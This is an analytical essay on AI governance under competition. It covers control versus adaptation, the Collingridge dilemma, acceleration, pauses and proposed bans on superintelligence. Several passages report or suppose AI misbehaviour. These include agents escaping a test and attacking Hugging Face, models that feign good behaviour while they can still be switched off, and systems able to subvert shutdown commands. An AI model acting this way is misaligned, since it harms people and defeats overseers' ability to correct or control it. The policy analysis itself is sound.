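# Control versus adaptation: managing rapid AI development under competition

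## What control and adaptation mean, and why competition makes the choice hard

Control and adaptation are two ways of managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Control measures change which AI systems developers build, how fast they build them and who can use them. Adaptation measures reduce the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The two can work together, but how much weight to put on each became an open dispute in 2026, when AI began to improve faster while the companies and countries building it were competing with one another.

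Suppose a company has trained a model far stronger than anything on the market, and its nearest rival is a few months behind. The company can sell the model now and take the customers, hold it back even though the rival will probably release something similar, or spend those months preparing other people for what such models can do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, faced roughly this choice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the model, the company predicted that the same ability would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely.

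### One risk, two responses

Control, for AI-assisted hacking, means limiting who has the model. Adaptation means repairing software so that whoever gets such a model later finds less to attack. Anthropic did both with Mythos Preview. It kept the model off general sale and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code for flaws. One flaw the model found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

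Fixing the flaws turned out to be the slow part. Anthropic's own figures, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), show that by late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The count is a little unfair to the maintainers, since most of the flaws were still within the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some patches go unannounced. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. By October Anthropic had moved to three tiers of access, under which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests.

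Withholding the model or patching the flaws would have been weak alone. Unpatched flaws remain open to the next developer's model, and if the first model isn't withheld, patching starts on the same day as the attacks. The important factor is the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and control is one way to lengthen it.

The distinction itself comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, who call control measures "capability-modifying interventions" and set out a framework of adaptive measures to go beside them. Their test is what a measure leaves fixed. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and works on the harm that follows. They compare it with climate policy, where cutting emissions is one job and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway is another.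 Some measures fall on the less obvious side of this line. Training a model to refuse hacking requests is control, because it changes what users can get from the model. A law that punishes people for hacking with AI is adaptation, however much it may sound like control, because the model and the access to it stay as they were. (AI researchers also use "control" for the technical containment of a model that might misbehave, which is a different subject.)

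### Why control gets harder to apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a lot of compute, the processing power for training and running AI models. Compute is expensive, so few companies build frontier models, and a government that wants to control frontier development has few companies to deal with.

That advantage wears off for any fixed level of capability, because the cost of reaching it falls. Bernardi and colleagues give the dated but still useful example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took at least $4.6 million of compute to train by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability would therefore reach ever smaller developers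 and perhaps eventually individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. A rule that applies only to the current frontier stays enforceable for longer, but it lets older capabilities spread.

Models also spread in other ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Restricted weights can also leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a rival narrow the gap without access to the stronger model's weights. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants measures against unauthorised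 distillation as well as limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. It is "full" when no humans take part. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that left unchecked it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. When AI improves faster, a lead of a few months also becomes a larger lead in capability, so the company in front has more to lose by waiting, and everyone else has more to adapt to in the same time.

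### The Collingridge dilemma

Knowing when to step in is an old problem in the study of technology, best known from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

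*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed or used, but nobody could foresee smog, lead in petrol or the way cars would rearrange social life. Now everyone can see these effects, but change is hard because so many other things depend on the car and would have to change with it.

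Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better prediction, as most attempts do. He argued that people deciding about a new technology act under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does only a little harm that they can undo quickly and cheaply. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, and to keeping future options open. Applied to AI, the advice favours giving users access to a model through a company's own servers over publishing its weights, since the company can later withdraw access but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

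Croy objected that making a technology easy to correct takes money and time, so a developer has to decide how much to invest in it. That decision depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody knows at the start. Croy argued that if ignorance were complete, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. He concluded that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should pursue some correctable options without requiring every option to be correctable. The objection seems right, but most of Collingridge's advice still holds for AI in 2026, where ignorance is far from complete. Anthropic did not have to guess whether Mythos Preview could find software flaws, because the model had already found some.

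Some past technologies are also evidence that the dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, cites civil aviation and nuclear power, where knowledge of the worst accidents was poor but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of safety. It places AI among the harder cases, technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that their risks depend on how people later use them.

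AI companies have used the dilemma to defend the timing of their support for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, Amodei cites it to explain why Anthropic had earlier favoured transparency laws over stricter ones. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have added paperwork and missed the real risks. He argued that because the dangers were now visible, governments should require outside testing of the most powerful models and be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. This fairly describes one half of the dilemma, the difficulty of writing rules before the risks are known. The other half is that the industry had become harder to change by 2026, because it was much larger and more valuable than in 2023.

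### The pacing problem

Even when people know what rule they want, they need time to make it. The "pacing problem" is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law does. (It has little to do with "pacing" as an AI policy, which means limiting the rate at which the most capable AI improves.) The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland explains that lawmakers write a rule for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until the rule no longer fits. He gives the example of privacy rules, which often failed because the practices they were meant to restrain had changed and the wording no longer covered them. A commentary in Lawfare describes the same weakness in American AI bills, whose definitions may not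 cover the models of a few years from now.

Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, lists among the causes of the gap between technological change and government's response a public that quickly absorbs new tools and expects better ones, and a government that has become less able to respond. The gap is unusually wide for AI. In four years, Amodei noted, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years over a single act.

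The pacing problem makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. There may be a period when people know enough about a technology to regulate it and can still change it without too much difficulty. If that period is shorter than the time it takes to pass a law, legislators can miss it even if they make no mistakes. This is one reason so much of the debate over AI concerns voluntary steps by companies, which can take effect in weeks. It is also why people keep debating whether competing companies will take them.

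### What competition adds

The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds this pattern throughout environmental policy, and it also holds for a race between AI companies. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business but spare the world $20 billion in expected damage. If the developer would bear 1% of that damage, the delay would save it only $200 million. Waiting would therefore cost the developer a net $800 million, even though the world as a whole would be $19 billion better off.

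That calculation leaves out competitors. A competitor further weakens the case for waiting, because its own release may do the same damage. If the competitor is three months behind, waiting delays the damage by at most about three months, however long the developer is prepared to wait, and the customers the developer loses may never come back. Both companies might prefer that both wait, yet each might still release. Adaptation does not require the rival's agreement in this way, but the rival's release date limits the time available for it.

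Competition also works against Collingridge's remedy. Croy observed that when time is short, as in a rush to be first to market, taking the less flexible course can be quite reasonable. Collingridge himself worried that rivals come to compete entirely over who can go furthest along one path and stop looking at others, a concern Genus and Stirling consider neglected.

Amodei and one of his critics agree about the basic incentive. Amodei wrote in September that commercial pressure could produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in a critical reply titled *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race for market share and investors' money was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He added that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Amodei's answer is a "race to the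 top", in which good practice attracts staff and customers and so forces rivals to copy it. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and that those companies then take an interest in it. The mechanism is plausible, but this is an interested party's recollection, and it does not show how large the effect is compared with a billion dollars of lost sales.

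Governments could change the incentive by making developers pay for more of the damage or by binding all of them to the same rule. But governments compete too. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic withheld a model as too dangerous to release, but also argued that the same dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead.

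### Four positions

Trump's remark briefly states the case for accelerating. Alberto notes that some people at the other end read Amodei's essay and thought slowing down was nowhere near enough. They want to halt the development of more capable AI. A pause is a halt that lasts for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and argues for pacing, in which training continues but capabilities improve more slowly. Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation as a complement to control. Many people combine these positions. Amodei, for example, asks for speed limits while his company gives defenders early access to a model. The positions still differ in what they try to change, and each rests on assumptions that supporters of the others dispute.

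| Position | What it tries to change | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Who leads, and how soon the benefits arrive | Falling behind is more dangerous than moving fast, and people can fix problems as they appear |
| Stop | Whether anyone builds more capable AI | The danger outweighs the benefits forgone, and rivals will stop too |
| Pace | How fast the most capable AI improves | Developers will use the extra time to make AI safer, and rivals will slow down or are too far behind to take the lead |
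| Adapt | How much harm a capability does once it has spread | Defences can be ready in time, and the harm is of a kind that defences can limit or repair |

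## The case for accelerating

The American government has favoured speed since January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight and told federal agencies to plan for lasting American dominance. Vice President JD Vance made the priorities clear in Paris that February, saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. The plan presented AI as a race in which the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It left some room for safety, including federal testing of frontier models for national security risks.

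Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for much the same reasons. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He had the leading companies sign an accord that relies mostly on self-policing. He thinks the industry already has enough regulation, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

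The idea behind this policy is older than the race with China. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try out new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems if and when they appear. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Thierer allows an exception when there is a compelling argument that an invention will do serious harm. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether that exception applies.

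### Who denies the danger and who accepts it

Some people who want faster AI development think the danger is small. In a September phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Trump said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." Huang, whose company would lose sales in a slowdown, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, is harder to classify. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan and admiring account, reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but thought people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. By September 2026 he was describing the public mood to CBS News as "a panic", but he added that the risks could be managed and that he wanted to "proceed safely".

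Others accept that the risks are serious but would press on anyway. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* cites Brad Medairy of the consultancy Booz Allen, who would prefer a global pause but thinks it is too late for one because adversaries' programmes are moving quickly. Justin Boitano of Nvidia similarly argued that if the United States slows down, the rest of the world won't. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. But he wanted the government to see new capabilities early so that it could strengthen critical systems, which is a form of adaptation.

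A disaster caused by AI would count heavily against Trump's view but would barely weaken Medairy's, because the more dangerous a technology is, the worse it may be for an adversary to have it first. Medairy's view would fail if the adversaries agreed to stop, or if they were too far behind to take advantage.

### Benefits, and learning by building

The simplest argument for speed is that the benefits of AI would arrive sooner. Amodei accepts this. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

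How much a slowdown would delay cures depends on how directly better models lead to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* quotes Amodei admitting in August that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises. In the same exchange, Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, complained that people assume smarter models lead directly to cures. New drugs must also go through clinical trials, which take years. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying frontier models by a year would delay a cure by less than a year, and researchers could keep using the models they have. The prospect of cures is therefore a stronger argument against restricting the use of existing AI than against slowing the training of new models.

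A second argument is that developers learn to make AI safe by building it and watching it fail. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he draws the opposite conclusion for 2026, when he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

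Supporters of acceleration can answer that stronger models fail in new ways that nobody can study in advance. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident was one of two things that convinced Amodei of the need to slow down, so he did learn from a failure. But learning from failures works only if they are small enough to recover from.

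On the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI writer Nathan Lambert called the step from such hacking to human extinction "a very, very big jump". He pointed out that banks are good at fixing fraud when somebody notices it. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both are responding to the same incident, but they disagree about how quickly such failures will grow. Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that do little damage and can be corrected supports building fast if Lambert is right, but counts against it if Amodei is right.

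### The overhang argument

A pause in training new models might store up progress instead of preventing it, because engineers would keep designing better chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these improvements at once. This unused potential is called an overhang. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the related argument that building powerful AI sooner would leave less of a compute overhang, so later progress would be slower and people would have more time to adapt. By September 2026, he was supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown.

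Suppose developers stop training for two years while usable compute keeps doubling every year. The first model after the pause can then use four times as much compute as the last one before it. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result each year, they contribute another factor of four, so effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) increases sixteenfold from one model to the next.

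Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level by the same date, but through a series of models, and people would have had a chance to find and fix each model's problems before the next one arrived. On these assumptions, the pause holds the frontier still for two years, and then capabilities jump suddenly. The pause could still be worthwhile if people use the two years well.

The jump shrinks if the pause also limits compute. If usable compute grows by 20% a year instead of doubling, it rises by a factor of only 1.44 over the two years. Even without a legal limit, compute would probably grow more slowly, because companies buy many of their chips expecting to train and sell new models.

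The jump also shrinks if algorithmic progress depends on experiments at the frontier. Suppose one of the two doublings in efficiency requires training models at the largest scale, which a pause would prevent. Algorithms then contribute a factor of two instead of four. Together with the slower growth in compute, this reduces the jump from sixteenfold to about threefold.

The use of AI in AI research makes the effect of a pause harder to judge. Freedom Bunker reports that in November the evaluator METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated that AI doing research might account for 80% of the speed-up. A pause would deny researchers better AI assistants, which should slow their work on algorithms, but they could use the idle chips to run many more copies of the existing assistants. It is unclear which effect would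 be larger.

A government could also end a pause in stages, for example by letting developers double their training compute every six months. Developers would be impatient, since each would know that its rivals had spare chips too. But the overhang argument is much weaker against such a pause than against one that stops training, does not restrict chips and ends on a single day. The argument is also weaker against pacing. If permitted training compute grows by 50% a year while available compute doubles annually, available compute will be about 1.8 times the permitted amount after two years.

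### Liability instead of regulation

Sacks's alternative to new rules is product liability law, which lets people sue manufacturers for harm from defective products. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks market pressure and the threat of lawsuits already discipline them. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News. So Sacks accepts that a company might have to stop, but he objects to the government deciding when.

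In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kessler (2026) describes how BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany for cars that let the driver read a book on some journeys. This year both companies paused the rollout, citing costs, and returned to systems that need the driver's attention. Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash if the driver was allowed to read, and the driver if the car required attention. If he is right, liability made two companies more cautious than their regulator. It also delayed a product that people wanted, which is accelerationists' usual objection to regulation.

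Liability can correct the incentive in the earlier example, where a developer would lose $1 billion by waiting but would do $20 billion of expected damage by releasing its model. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, it will wait. But suppose the $20 billion is a 1% chance of $2 trillion in damage, and the developer has only $50 billion to lose. Its expected loss from lawsuits is then 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. That is less than the $1 billion it would lose by waiting, so it is better off releasing the model. Lawsuits would also be impossible after human extinction.

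In a passage from his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that regulation should add to liability, and that following the rules should not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but sees no reason why that should count against regulation. He also cites the investor Mark Cuban's point that somebody still has to write new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply. On 9 December, the European Union will extend strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, to standalone software. It also has an AI Act, so its experience will not show how liability works without regulation.

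Supporters of light regulation also disagree about what developers should be liable for. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, compares AI to railways and electricity, whose suppliers have little or no liability in the United States for what their customers do. He thinks no company's balance sheet could bear the risk of paying for every customer's misuse. But he would hold a developer liable if its model escaped during a test and began to scam people. On that view, OpenAI would probably be liable for the attack on Hugging Face, while a developer whose customer used its model to attack a hospital often would not be. Relying on liability alone would therefore leave a large gap, since misuse by customers was one of the main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview.

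### Incumbents and officials

Since October 2025 Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A costly rule can protect the companies already in front, because a large company can afford the lawyers and tests it requires and a start-up may not be able to. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won.

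The details of a rule can support this suspicion. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a claim that Anthropic had circulated sample legislation that set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 computing operations in training. According to the same passage, the frontier is now at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If the claim is accurate, the law would have covered many companies well behind the frontier, although Amodei says he wants to regulate only or mainly the leaders. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold now and again as the frontier moves.

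Amodei rejects what he calls "a false choice" between spreading AI without regulation and concentrating it through regulation. He argues that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want, The Indian Express reports. That is a good reason to examine who benefits from each clause, but it does not show that every rule for frontier companies would protect them. Trump complained that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If so, it would not protect them.

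According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Someone who can block a model can also use that power to punish one company or favour another.

This is a serious concern, but the American government already uses such power without a law written for AI. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. A statute could at least state the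 grounds for blocking a model, set a deadline for the decision and let the company appeal to a court.

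## The case for stopping

Supporters of a halt agree with Amodei that advanced AI is dangerous, but they do not think that developing it more slowly would make it safe. They argue that nobody knows how to control an AI that outthinks people. Senator Bernie Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake and not just ease off the accelerator (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

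Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, set out the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost every mental task. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing down its goals, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Tests cannot reliably tell those goals apart, since a clever system with the wrong ones would also behave well for as long as people could switch it off. Once people can no longer switch it off, they cannot correct the mistake, so the method has to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could test it beforehand.

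If they are right, extra time is useful only for what people learn in it. Suppose a superintelligence built in 2028 would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe. If slower progress delays it to 2031, the chance is still 50% unless someone has found a better method by then. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means giving AI the goals its developers intend, would produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field understands so little of what it is building that a few years would hardly matter. Developers regularly correct faults in their models, which supports Amodei's view, but all of those models were weak enough to correct. A halt would not supply the missing method either. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, which would probably require a long halt.

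Another problem is knowing when to stop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that under Amodei's proposals companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Amodei replies that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the evidence may look reassuring until it is too late.

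### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. No pause followed, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue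 data centre.

The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The appeal was narrower than the 2023 letter in one way, because it did not cover ordinary AI products. But it did not specify who would declare a consensus, or how anyone would recognise a system on its way to superintelligence.

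MIRI researchers tried to answer the second question a month later with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 computing operations, tracked AI chips and kept existing, safe AI applications in use. The limit is about a thousandth of the compute at the 2026 frontier. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that compute halved each year, a developer could match the 2026 frontier after ten years without breaking the limit. A cap on compute alone would therefore only slow development. A lasting halt also has to restrict what researchers may discover or share, which is a much larger demand than closing some data centres.

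In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain took up the idea with bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

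They first declare what computing infrastructure they have. Then the whole world stops training new models. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that inspectors would probably enforce this by checking that data centres only run existing models, so people could keep using the AI they already had. According to Semafor, the pause would last "a couple of years".

Training resumes once the two governments agree on joint rules. Under the new regime, called Total Research Transparency, frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but the weights stay private to keep them from secret projects and terrorists. If one government dislikes something the other's companies are doing, the two can discuss it and perhaps ban it. The slowdown then lasts for most of the 2030s, while researchers work on alignment with the help of steadily better AI. People hand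 control to AI systems only when they are certain those systems are aligned.

Even a successful slowdown of this kind would require a great deal of adaptation. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government supports the rest with a "Citizen's Dividend".

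Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives several reasons to resume training in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Agreements fall apart, so the two countries should get what they want from theirs within a decade or two. Inspectors could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, but a government that hid the other 1.5% might use them to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over ten years. And as chips and algorithms improve, training such an AI will eventually take no more hardware than a university owns, and then nobody could police an agreement between countries that do not trust each other.

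The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause "Plan S" and has some sympathy for it. It recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would do little for safety research. But the group thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and set off another race.

Plan A's weakness is political. Alexander acknowledges that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they really would. Semafor's reviewer found it a bit like a fairy tale, and the group expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Plan A's case for Chinese consent is stronger than it first sounds, because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Xi Jinping did reject Amodei's proposed slowdown, but that proposal came with limits on chip sales to China, so it did not offer a tie.

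### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, without waiting for a deal with China. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and immediately pause other advanced AI.

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would cover more systems than the bill's first criterion, since a model can match people on many tasks without surpassing them on most.

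The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about a hundredth of the frontier figure. It ends when a new, cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities (such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command), and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

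A separate part of the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any AI system with even one "precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The section-by-section summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. In the sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

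People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, in a month when others resigned or issued public warnings. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to the same article, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump had told the United Nations the day before that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He wanted to use the word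 in place of "artificial intelligence" because it sounded better, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know what it meant.

### Stopping alone or together

A halt is unilateral if one country or company stops alone and coordinated if rivals stop together. Either kind can be temporary or permanent. Plan A is a coordinated, temporary halt, and MIRI's treaty is a coordinated halt that lasts until AI development can proceed safely. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause and a permanent ban, both unilateral, with an instruction to seek international agreements. Many objections to "a pause" apply to only one of these types of halt.

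The most common objection to a pause is that it only changes who leads. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and stops for two years. If China keeps up its pace, it catches up after nine months and leads for the remaining fifteen. Plan A's supporters accept this reasoning, which is why their plan centres on a deal with China. The objection applies to a joint halt only if China cheats.

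Yudkowsky and Soares defend even a unilateral halt. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference to the victims which country built it, so there is nothing to gain by winning. That follows from their premises, but a country that stops alone still delays the catastrophe by only the length of its lead. Export controls could lengthen the delay by holding back the rival, and the bill would make such controls part of American policy. Otherwise, the main hope for a unilateral halt is that it persuades others to join.

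The heads of AI companies have made their support conditional on others doing the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An act of Congress could bind every company in the United States, which would meet part of Hassabis's condition, but it would not bind companies in China.

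### Getting out of a halt

Critics of temporary halts suspect that they would become permanent, and the Sanders–Casar bill gives them some reason to. Its pause ends when a department is staffed and has written rules, so the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm officials, or a president could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules. The end date would not depend on whether anyone had learned to control advanced AI in either case. The October 2025 statement sets a more sensible condition, scientific consensus, but researchers who disagree about the danger now may still disagree in twenty years.

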